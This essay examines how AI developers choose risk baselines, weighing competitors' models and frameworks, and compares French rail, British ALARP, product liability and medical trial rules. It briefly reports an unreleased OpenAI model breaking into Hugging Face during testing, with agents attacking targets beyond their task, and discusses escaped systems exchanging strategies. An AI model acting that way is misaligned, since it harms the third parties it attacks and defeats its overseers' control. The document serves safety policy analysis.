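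## What happens when the baseline is a competitor's model?

In the comparisons so far, developers were looking for a better safeguard, but a developer can also use a comparison to argue for a weaker one. If a rival's model already gives attackers the same help, blocking them may prevent little harm, because they can use the rival's model.

In the earlier invented example, the yearly chance of an attack was 100 in a million without the model, 120 with the model unfiltered and 105 with it filtered. Suppose a rival releases a similar unfiltered model first, which raises the risk to 120. If the same attackers would use either model, a second unfiltered release adds almost no risk, so filtering it would prevent very little. The marginal risk of releasing without a filter has fallen from 20 in a million to about zero, even though the overall risk of an attack has risen.

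*Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, a 2025 workshop paper by Michael Chen and Jide Alaga, distinguishes two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is the risk in a world without advanced AI models, where an attacker has to rely on resources such as search engines and human experts. A post-AI baseline includes the models that other developers have already released. In the example, the pre-AI baseline stays at 100 whatever the rival does, while the post-AI baseline rises to 120.

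*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research nonprofit GovAI, examines how AI companies choose between such baselines. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, and at least six referred in some way to risk relative to competitors. Microsoft, for instance, considers how much help a model gives beyond current tools, including open-weight models. Meta treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two developers released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would count as critical, because an attacker denied one could use the other.

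### What the companies have promised

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all leave room for a competitor's behaviour to affect their own, but they do so in different ways.

| Framework | What the company may do | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones | Confirm the facts rigorously, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share supporting information |
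| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adjust its security level if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security | None in the clause itself |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Continue partly because its own models add little to a high industry-wide risk | Analyse competitors, benefits and its own advocacy, and get extra approval if the argument plays a major role |

OpenAI's conditions are the most specific, and they require it to remain more protective than a careless rival. But the framework may soon change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

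In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It had removed that line by September, but still argued that some protections are worth much less to society unless the whole industry uses them.

Anthropic has moved in the other direction. As Williams and colleagues recount, its original 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

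Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The newest version it listed as of 2 December, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic plans to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic also thinks that if AI begins to automate AI research, every leading developer should be able to show that even attackers backed by powerful states couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that higher standard alone.

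The policy also limits how far Anthropic can use a rival's behaviour to make its own risks look small. The company must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if the marginal risk is limited. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve its risk reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. These checks are useful, but Anthropic decides for itself whether the role is "major", and the policy sets no fixed limit beyond which the board or the trust must refuse.

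An appendix adds commitments for particular situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research), it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them. If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This last commitment is close to a best-available comparison in which the alternatives are competitors' safeguards.

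None of these promises requires a delay when rivals are close behind and careless, the situation that prompted the rewrite and one that may be likely. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the research threshold on the basis of the models it expects to build, though it didn't think its newest model had crossed that threshold. To claim a clear lead, the company would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model. Such evidence will be hard to find if, as its chief executive says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

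### The case against pausing alone

Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs. A company that pays for such a measure while its rivals don't has less computing left for research and customers. If the measure also prevents no harm because attackers can use another model, the money would be better spent on a threat the company can affect.

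Anthropic extends this by describing a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but no one can secure that outcome alone. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, so one company that pauses removes only its own contribution. Its customers can move to rivals with weaker safeguards, and it loses the revenue and advanced models it needs for safety research. In Anthropic's words, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

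Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds that a careful company can improve its rivals' safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and partly because of AI's benefits.

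This argument depends on how much a company changes its rivals' behaviour. Suppose the rivals would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the careful company stopped. If it continues, its safety research and example lower their risk to 8%, while its own models carry an independent risk of 1%. The total is then

1 − (0.92 × 0.99) ≈ 8.9%,

so continuing is safer. But if competition from the careful company makes its rivals hurry, their risk might fall only to 9.5%. The total would then be about 10.4%, and stopping would be safer. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

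Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can pull others toward better practices more strongly, but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race toward more powerful AI as well as toward better safety, and that even the best current practices are badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can still influence others from second place.

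That admission matters because Amodei's claim is a baseline argument. He writes that Anthropic set out to reduce the overall risk compared with a world in which it didn't exist. Even if it has succeeded, it might have reduced the risk more by staying slightly behind its rivals, keeping most of its influence while speeding up AI development less.

Developers can also pause temporarily instead of halting permanently. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI paused training in July 2026 and again in September. Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Eadicicco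 (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

So companies do pause alone, at least for short periods. If two companies are three months apart, a six-week pause is nearly half the gap, which is a significant loss, but the company that paused can still compete. These pauses are only weak evidence about what would happen if one company stopped for a year or more, which is when Anthropic's argument is most plausible.

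### What a company has to know about its rival

Williams and colleagues argue that before a company can say weaker safeguards would make little difference, it has to establish that the rival's model has passed the relevant danger threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

Companies struggle to judge what their own models can do, let alone a rival's. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 because it had underestimated what the model could do. To assess a rival's model, a company may have to rely solely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods.

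Shared measures could help but have problems too. OpenAI has suggested basing capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture some of the ability models gain from reasoning step by step.

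Safeguards are even harder to see from outside. Companies keep some of them secret, and a model's answers may not reveal what its developer did before release. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. If a company doesn't recognize a competitor's safeguard and assumes there is none, it may weaken its own safeguards without good reason.

Errors in estimating rivals' risk tend to loosen a company's own standard, because the company acts on the comparison only when a rival looks worse. Suppose five rivals all have a true risk of 100, and a company's estimates of them are typically off by about 20 in either direction. The highest of the five estimates will average about 123. If the company uses the worst-looking rival as its baseline, it will on average allow itself about 23% more risk than any rival creates. It may also want to find its own safeguards unusually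 strong, which would make the error larger.

Better access would reduce these errors. Williams and colleagues note that companies have sometimes worked together on evaluations. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and commits Anthropic to doing so. Evaluators working inside several companies could compare safeguards that each company's competitors can't see.

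### When misuse risk stays the same

Even with perfect information about a rival, a company would need to know how attackers behave. According to Williams and colleagues, lowering a company's safeguards to a rival's level leaves misuse risk unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together.

Suppose 100 groups want help with a cyberattack. The rival's model gives each a 10% chance of success, and the first company's guarded model gives each 1%. If all the groups know about the rival's model and can easily use it, about ten will succeed whether or not the first company removes its safeguards.

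Now suppose 30 of the groups have never heard of the rival's model or can't get it to run. They use the first company's model, so the expected number of successes is

70 × 0.10 + 30 × 0.01 = 7.3.

Without safeguards on the first company's model, it rises 37%, to 10. Williams and colleagues question the assumptions of awareness and easy switching. For instance, an attacker may choose a famous model over a more dangerous one, and open-weight models can be harder to set up than a hosted chatbot.

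Two models used together would probably help an attacker more than either would alone, because one might be better at finding a flaw in a program and the other at writing the code to exploit it. Suppose using two unguarded models together raised the chance of a successful attack to 15%. If a company removed its safeguards when a competitor's model already had none, the result could be as many as 15 successful attacks in 100 attempts, more than either model would allow alone.

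### Why accidents and loss of control add up

Attackers can choose the least protected model, so one company's safeguards may not affect them. But ordinary users don't look for a model that will harm them by accident. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the harm is no smaller because a competitor's chatbot is worse.

Suppose a company has 100 million users and its safeguards keep serious accidents to 1 per million users a year, while its rival has 3 per million. If the company weakens its safeguards to match, accidents among its users rise from 100 to 300 a year, and the rival's accidents continue as before. Williams and colleagues expect harms such as assistance with suicide to grow in this way, because more people would be using a less protected model.

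The risk of losing control of an AI system also grows with the number of systems that could escape. If each of n models independently has a chance p of causing such an event, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each model independently carries a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, two models have a combined risk of just under 2%, and ten have a combined risk of about 9.6%. The tenth model adds 0.91 percentage points, almost as much as the first. The fact that competitors are already taking this risk is therefore a poor justification for another developer to take it too.

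If existing models have a chance R of causing a catastrophe, a new model with a chance p of causing one raises the total risk by (1 − R) × p. When R is 90%, a new model with a 1% risk adds only 0.1 percentage points. The argument that a new model adds little risk is therefore convincing for loss of control only if disaster is already almost certain, and a company that believed this would have much more urgent priorities than relaxing its safeguards.

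The formula assumes that the models fail independently. If they would all fail for the same reason, an extra model adds less risk. But models could also make one another more dangerous. Williams and colleagues worry that escaped systems might exchange code and strategies. In the Hugging Face incident, as Amodei describes it, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Those agents all came from one company, so the incident doesn't show that rivals' models would cooperate, but it makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

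### How small increases accumulate

A company may also accept a small increase in risk each time, with the latest models as its baseline. If each of ten releases leaves the total risk 5% higher than the release before, the final level is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times the original. The risk has risen by 63%, although every release passed a rule allowing no more than a 5% increase. With a baseline fixed at the start, the second release would already have failed, at 10.25% above it.

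Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Using competitors' models as the baseline speeds it up, because every company's release can move the baseline for all the others. Suppose five companies each release two models a year, and each model is 5% riskier than its baseline. If a company uses its own previous model as the baseline, the risk from its models rises by about 34% in three years. If all five use the newest model on the market, from any company, there are ten 5% increases a year, and the risk after three years is more than four times what it was.

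People may not notice the individual steps. It can take millions of attempts to detect even that a filter's failure rate has halved, and a 5% change is far harder to detect. A company could test a new model honestly, find no measurable increase, and still contribute to the drift.

Standards can also fall suddenly. If one company drops its safeguards, its rivals may cite this as a reason to lower theirs, so that the least responsible company sets the standard. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would keep it from lowering its safeguards to that company's level. The promise would be less effective against gradual drift, because a more capable model with slightly better safeguards can still be more dangerous than the one before.

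### Is marginal risk ever a good reason?

Forbidding companies from relying on marginal risk at all would rule out some sensible decisions, although it would be simpler. Google DeepMind's security clause is useful when the comparison is with an open-weight model. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little dangerous ability by stealing a company's own. Spending heavily to guard it would then do little for public safety, and the EU's Code of Practice seems to allow for this too. The argument is weaker if the rival's model is available only through an online service, because its weights are still secret and a thief who fails to steal one company's weights may try the other's.

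Slightly loosening a safeguard can also reduce harm if it keeps people from moving to a less safe product. In the accident example, suppose the strict safeguards annoy 20 million of the 100 million users enough that they move to the rival. The original users then have 80 + 60 = 140 accidents. If a small relaxation raised the company's rate to 1.2 per million but kept all its users, the total would be 120. This could justify a limited relaxation, but not matching the rival's safeguards, which would produce 300 accidents.

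In other cases a company may be right that a safeguard achieves nothing but still be wrong to reduce its safety work overall. If attackers would switch to another model, the engineers who maintain the safeguard could work on preventing accidents or loss of control instead. A competitor's carelessness is a much weaker reason to do less about those risks.

The deeper objection is that marginal contributions can all be tiny while the total harm is large. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully claim that the worker would have developed the cancer even without that mine. Each mine's marginal contribution is therefore zero, yet together the mines caused the cancer. Some courts would hold every owner liable.

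Other industries rarely accept a competitor's worse safety record as an excuse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor has had more deaths, and European railways compare new systems with the existing standard of safety rather than with their worst competitor. Biosecurity is a partial exception, because allowing one more laboratory to work with a virus may add relatively little risk if several already do. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so a regulator can monitor the total risk.

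A company can use marginal risk to show that a particular safeguard makes no difference, provided it also counts accidents and loss of control. But this doesn't show that the resulting danger is acceptable, since the total risk may already be too high.

A binding rule for every developer would change the baseline, since no company could then point to a rival with weaker safeguards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared safety standards. According to 凤凰网, they argue that such standards would stop careful companies from falling behind. Amodei also wants common limits on the pace of progress, but notes that some forms of coordination between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

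## How do railways, workplaces and medicine choose the comparison?

Railways, factories and hospitals have long had binding safety rules, but the rules use different comparisons. French engineers have to show that a new tram or metro line is at least as safe as an existing one. British employers have to show that they couldn't reasonably have done more. Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether to test a new treatment against a placebo or against the best treatment available.

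### At least as good as the last one

The French rule is known as GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk acceptance criteria*, translate it as a requirement that new guided transport, such as a railway or tramway, offer a level of risk "globally at least as good" as any equivalent existing system. "Globally" here means overall. In the earlier notation, the rule is

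R(new) ≤ R(existing),

which makes it a baseline argument with legal force.

French law now calls the rule GAME, with *équivalent* in place of *aussi bon*. STRMTG, the state's technical service for guided transport, dates the legal duty for urban systems to a 2003 decree. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) explains how to apply the current version. Because the comparison applies to the system overall, engineers can make up for a part that is weaker than the reference with another device or an operating rule, perhaps by running trams more slowly round a sharp bend. But they can't use a reduction in accidents that hurt one person at a time to offset a higher risk of derailments, collisions or fires, which can kill many people at once.

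French tram operators also can't count the lives saved when people take the tram instead of driving. STRMTG thinks that counting them would inevitably make future systems less safe. An AI company can sometimes justify loosening a safeguard because this keeps users from moving to a less safe product, but a French tram operator couldn't argue this way.

The existing system used as the reference must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect, and STRMTG prefers recent systems. It must do a comparable job in comparable conditions, so engineers compare a metro with another metro. State inspectors must also accept it. Engineers must list every difference between the standards behind the reference system and today's standards, and either close each gap or justify it. A new system cannot get permission to open merely by matching an unsatisfactory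 one.

Under these conditions, the baseline is itself acceptably safe, a premise that Lee and colleagues often found missing in AI. GAMAB also allows no increase in risk from one system to the next. Haugen and Rausand say that it requires continuous improvement, but "at least as good" permits a new line that is only as safe as the old one. The pressure to improve comes mainly from the duty to keep up with newer standards.

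Engineers can use a reference system, follow recognized standards, or analyse the risk of each possible accident. Castellani (2017) lists these three options in a training course on the European rules for significant railway changes.

Germany has used a limit on the risk that a new transport system may add. Haugen and Rausand explain that engineers start from the yearly risk of death among children aged 5 to 15, the safest age group, from work, machines, transport, sport and similar causes. That risk is 2 in 10,000, and a new system may add no more than 5% of it, or 1 in 100,000. The calculation doesn't include the risk of existing railways, so a dangerous railway can't be used to justify another.

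### What more could the owner have done?

A new railway line can pass GAMAB even if its designers ignored a cheap way to make it safer. The British rule, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), is meant to prevent this.

The gross disproportion test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a civil claim over the death of a miner who was killed when part of the side of an underground road fell on him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. CASCAIDr's 2017 summary of the case explains that the owner could escape liability only by proving that this had not been reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. Only a "gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice, would excuse the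 owner.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still uses Asquith's definition. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* tells inspectors to presume that an employer should adopt a safety measure unless the employer shows that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

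Most cases never reach this kind of weighing. Inspectors first ask whether the employer follows good practice, meaning standards that HSE, after discussion with employers, unions and others, has recognized as satisfying the law. An employer who wants to do something different must show that it works at least as well. For complex hazards or new technology, the employer should follow good practice where it applies and then consider what more is possible.

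When the answer isn't obvious, engineers can put numbers on it. Let C be the yearly cost of a measure, D the number of deaths it would prevent per year on average, and V the value of preventing one death. The disproportion factor is

F = (C / D) / V.

UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of British pipeline operators, sets V at a minimum of £2.5 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject any measure with F above 1, but under ALARP the employer may still have to adopt it.

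How far above 1 counts as "gross" depends on the risk. HSE has no fixed formula, but describes rules of thumb that nuclear inspectors took from a 1987 public inquiry: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 to operators that have no figure of their own. The weighing applies to risks between two limits. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is normally unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and one below 1 in a million usually needs no action beyond good practice.

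Suppose an existing tram line causes an average of 0.10 deaths a year, and a new line would cause 0.08. The new line's designers could add barriers at crossings and then an automatic braking system. The figures are invented, and the risks lie between the two limits.

| Design | Deaths per year | Added cost per year | Cost per death prevented by the addition | Factor F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing line | 0.10 | – | – | – |
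| New line | 0.08 | – | – | – |
| New line with barriers | 0.05 | £120,000 | £4 million | 1.6 |
| New line with barriers and automatic braking | 0.045 | a further £250,000 | £50 million | 20 |

The new line passes GAMAB without either addition, because it would cause 20% fewer deaths than the old one. If a current standard called for barriers, the French rule would also require the designers to add them or justify leaving them out. But without barriers the line fails ALARP. They cost 1.6 times the £75,000 a year that the calculation assigns to the lives saved, and even the lowest rule of thumb requires a higher ratio to justify leaving them out. Under ALARP, the designers could leave out the automatic braking, although it would make the line safer still.

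ALARP doesn't require the safest option. In its list of common misunderstandings, HSE explains that the best available control is not necessarily reasonably practicable, and that a standard doesn't become compulsory because a few employers have adopted it. An older factory may not need to meet modern standards if the upgrade would cost far too much, though it may need a partial upgrade. For environmental protection, however, the UK government's *Application of ALARP and BAT in nuclear industry* describes a separate legal duty to use the "best available techniques".

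ALARP, the requirement to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", is stricter than a baseline set by what competitors do. A first-hand account on the blog Freewheeling describes a British railway whose automatic train protection system was nearly obsolete by 2011. Almost every other railway in the country ran without one, but the company concluded that it couldn't drop the system, because keeping it running was expensive but practicable. Its engineers eventually found a replacement, an enhanced version of the industry's standard equipment, that reduced risk by the same amount overall.

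### Testing one measure at a time

ALARP comes closer than GAMAB to a best-available comparison, but in practice engineers often compare each measure separately with the existing system. UKOPA gives the example of a suburban pipeline, using fictional costs and risks. Extra patrols would cost £2,700 a year, with a disproportion factor of 4.1, and concrete slabs over the pipe would cost £3,125 a year, with a factor of 3.4. Neither cost is grossly disproportionate, so the operator has to do more than it does now. UKOPA leaves open whether to choose the patrols, the slabs or both.

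The answer can depend on which measure the operator considers first. In UKOPA's figures, patrols remove about 60% of the risk and slabs about 83%. Assuming the two work independently, if the operator starts patrols and then considers slabs, the slabs have a factor of about 8.5, which is below 10, so it must add them. If it lays slabs first, less risk remains for patrols to reduce, so their factor is about 23 and the operator can stop. An operator that compared all the combinations at the outset would find that slabs alone are enough.

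Comparing an expensive measure only with the existing system can also hide how little more it achieves than a cheaper one. In UKOPA's second example, slabs along a rural pipeline have a factor of 10.1, which is borderline, and thicker pipe has a factor of 24.9, which is too high. Compared with leaving the pipeline as it is, thicker pipe would cost £62 million per death prevented. Compared with the slabs, it would cost £15,625 more a year and prevent only about 0.00003 more deaths a year, which is £494 million per additional death prevented.

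A measure can also require sacrifices other than money. In *Are we reasonable about reasonable practicability?*, Ganthy argues that railway engineers should judge a measure by its effects on every risk in the network, since it can cause harm further along the line or at a later time. Engineers who reduce each risk separately can miss such harm.

The UK government's *Nuclear regulatory review 2025* (2025) criticises ALARP more broadly for sometimes working as a ratchet. The latest plant design becomes the new standard of good practice, which inspectors and operators then treat as compulsory even when the risk hasn't changed. In one case, the designers of a reactor added costly air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. In another, an inspector suggested alternatives for handling spent fuel, including a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. The regulator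 accepted the original design after much delay and expense.

The review also points out that regulators can't consider cleaner air and lower carbon emissions when they decide about a particular nuclear plant. If safety requirements stop the plant from opening, people may breathe more pollution from gas power. French officials have a good reason to exclude former motorists from their calculations, but leaving out the effects of not building something can also make people less safe.

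With a factor of 10, an operator may have to spend £25 million to prevent one death. The public is safer if that money comes out of profits. But if it would otherwise have paid for measures that prevent a death for £2.5 million each, the operator prevents one death instead of ten. ONR, the nuclear regulator, doesn't consider whether an operator can afford a measure. This stops companies from using a lack of money as an excuse, but it also means that nobody asks what the operator will cut to pay for the measure.

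British lawyers disagree about whether the law requires gross disproportion. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* notes that Edwards was an injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. In 2011, a Supreme Court judge called the test an "unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law, and Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* cites this remark in support of reform. The nuclear review recommended replacing the test with one of plain proportionality. In March 2026, the UK government promised legislation to clarify what proportionality means, after a consultation meant to ensure that the change doesn't reduce protection.

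American product liability law instead puts the burden of proof on the person who claims that a product's design was defective. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out a widely used test in its 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The claimant generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The alternative needn't be on sale anywhere, so a manufacturer can lose even if all its competitors made the same mistake. But the alternative must be safer overall. A guard that would have saved the injured person's hand doesn't count if it would have caused equally serious injuries of another kind. States vary, and some consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

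### Placebo or the best treatment?

A placebo-controlled trial compares a new treatment with a dummy, which is like testing an AI filter against no filter. An active-controlled trial compares the new treatment with one that already works, which is like testing the filter against another filter.

The best-known dispute over this choice concerned pregnant women with HIV. In 1994, researchers reported that a long course of the drug zidovudine, given to mothers and their newborns, cut the share of babies infected from 25.5% to 8.3%. The drug cost about $800 per mother and child, far more than many poorer countries could pay. Researchers, many of them funded by the American government, therefore began testing shorter courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, mostly against placebos.

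Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American consumer group Public Citizen, attacked these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. They argued that researchers should compare the short course with the long one, because an effective treatment already existed. Giving women a placebo, they said, would let babies become infected when the researchers knew how to protect them, and no ethics committee in the United States would allow such a trial there.

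Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who led the two main American health agencies involved, replied in the same journal that the women would otherwise have received no drug, so their governments needed to know whether an affordable course was better than nothing. They added that the rate of infection without treatment varies from place to place, so it is risky to use the rate from an earlier trial.

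Two trials in Thailand show what each comparison could reveal. In the first, with about 400 women, the short course halved the risk of infection, from 18.9% of babies in the placebo group to 9.4%. Compared with the untreated group from 1994, it would have seemed to cut the risk by nearly two-thirds, which supports Varmus and Satcher's concern about borrowed figures. But roughly 19 fewer babies in the placebo group would have been infected if their mothers had received the short course.

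In the second trial, researchers gave more than 1,400 women and their babies courses of different lengths, with no placebo. At an early check, 10.5% of babies in the shortest-course group had become infected, compared with 4.1% in the longest-course group, and the researchers stopped using the shortest course. The first trial had shown that a short course was far better than nothing, but this comparison showed that it was far from the best. The researchers also found that a long course for the mother and a short one for the baby worked about as well as a long course for both, so babies could be given less treatment without losing protection.

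The 2024 version of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of research ethics, requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one, with two exceptions. They may use a placebo if no proven treatment exists, or if there are compelling scientific reasons and the patients will face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm from missing the best treatment. HIV infection is irreversible, so the 1997 trials would be very hard to justify under the second exception. The Declaration doesn't specify whether "best proven" means the best in the world or the best available to local patients, which was much of what the two sides disagreed about.

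Developers who test AI safeguards with simulated attacks rarely face this dilemma, because nobody gets hurt when an unfiltered model fails a test. They can compare a new filter with both no filter and the best rival filter.

### When "not much worse" adds up

A new treatment doesn't always have to beat the old one. If it is cheaper or has fewer side effects, doctors may accept a small loss of effectiveness. Researchers test for this with a non-inferiority trial. They choose a margin M, the largest loss they would accept, and approve the treatment if

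(cure rate of old − cure rate of new) + uncertainty < M,

where the uncertainty is half the width of the 95% confidence interval.

This could lead to a gradual decline that statisticians call biocreep. Suppose 50% of patients with an infection recover without treatment, the standard drug cures 80%, and M is 10 percentage points. A new drug that cures 75% passes and becomes the standard. The next one cures 70%. After six steps the standard drug cures 50%, the same as a placebo, although each new drug was "non-inferior" in its trial. The AI releases in the previous section, each slightly riskier than the last, followed the same pattern.

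The allowance for uncertainty makes such a series unlikely. With 400 patients on each drug, a drug that is truly five points worse would pass the first trial only about 40% of the time, while an equally good drug would pass about 94% of the time. The chance that all six successively worse drugs would pass is less than one in 200. Companies also try to develop drugs better than the standard, and some succeed.

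Simulations support this. Scott Emerson and Siobhan Everson-Stewart, in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* (2010), varied how good the new drugs were, which drug served as the comparator and how researchers allowed for uncertainty. Biocreep was rare unless the standard drug's effect changed between trials, as can happen with antibiotics when bacteria become resistant. If the standard drug then cures only 60% of patients, a new drug that cures 55% is barely better than no treatment, but it would still pass about 30% of the time with the old margin.

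Reviews of real trials are also fairly reassuring. Soonawala and colleagues (2010) combined 175 comparisons from 170 non-inferiority trials. On average, the new treatments did almost exactly as well as the standard ones (a ratio of 0.994, where 1 means no difference). The result was nearly the same for the treatments that researchers had declared non-inferior. However, an average across many diseases could hide a decline in the treatment of one of them, and the review included only published trials.

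Regulators try to prevent drift by tying the margin to the standard drug's benefit over a placebo. In its 2016 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration tells companies to estimate that benefit and choose a margin that preserves a good part of it. It is also safer to compare each new drug with the best treatment than with the most recently approved one.

### Health lost elsewhere

Treatments that each improve on earlier ones can still do harm together if they take money from something more valuable. Huseyin Naci and colleagues tested this in a 2024 *Lancet* study of new drugs in England from 2000 to 2020, all of which the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had recommended to the National Health Service (NHS). Health economists measure health benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health.

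About 19.8 million patients received the drugs and gained an estimated 3.75 million QALYs. The drugs added £75.1 billion to the health service's costs. Naci and colleagues assumed that existing services would have produced one QALY for every £15,000, so spending the same money on those services could have produced about 5 million QALYs. On that estimate, the drugs left the population 1.25 million QALYs worse off.

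For most of this period, NICE usually accepted drugs that cost up to £20,000 or £30,000 per QALY, and the typical figure rose to about £28,600 in 2020. If other services produce a QALY for £15,000, spending £28,600 on a new drug gains one QALY but loses about 1.9 elsewhere. The patients who gain are easy to identify, but those who lose may have waited longer for an operation or never seen a nurse, and no trial of the drug includes them.

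The conclusion depends heavily on the £15,000. If other services need k pounds to produce a QALY, the net effect in millions of QALYs is

3.75 − 75,100 / k.

| Cost of a QALY from other services (k) | QALYs lost elsewhere (millions) | Net effect (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 7.5 | −3.8 |
| £15,000 | 5.0 | −1.3 |
| £20,000 | 3.8 | about 0 |
| £30,000 | 2.5 | +1.2 |

Estimates of k come mainly from comparing English areas with different health budgets and death rates. In 2013, economists at the Office of Health Economics, which the drug industry's trade association founded, criticized an early version of this work. They said it needed strong assumptions to infer effects on quality of life from effects on deaths, and to extend the results to care that rarely affects death rates. These objections are reasonable, but they don't show that the true figure is higher.

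The estimate is uncertain in other ways. Drug companies often give confidential discounts, and if the true cost was a quarter lower than estimated, the loss would disappear. Many drugs also become much cheaper when their patents expire, and the study doesn't count savings after 2020. QALYs leave out some benefits, such as patients returning to work, although the services that lost funding would have produced some of these benefits too. And the government might not have given the NHS the same budget if the NHS had spent less on drugs.

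The study therefore shows that the new drugs could have done net harm, though it doesn't prove that they did. This was possible even though the drugs helped the patients who took them and an expert body had checked their value. Approving one drug at a time can't rule this out unless the price limit reflects what the money would achieve elsewhere. An AI safety team with a fixed number of reviewers could have the same problem if each new check takes some of them away from work that prevents more harm.

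### What AI developers would need to copy these rules

AI developers have much less evidence about failures than metro operators or drug researchers do. A metro that has run for years has a record of accidents and near misses, and a drug trial counts the patients who recover. This is partly a difference of degree, because pipeline explosions are also rare, and HSE warns that estimates of how often they happen can be very uncertain. But those estimates come from equipment that fails in similar ways from year to year.

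AI models change so fast that few of today's leading models could serve as a reference for a new one under STRMTG's two-year rule. STRMTG's guide also leaves out vandalism and suspicious packages, while deliberate misuse is one of the main risks of AI. Because attackers adapt, a safeguard's past success may become a poor predictor of its future success, much as a standard antibiotic may stop being a good comparator once bacteria resist it.

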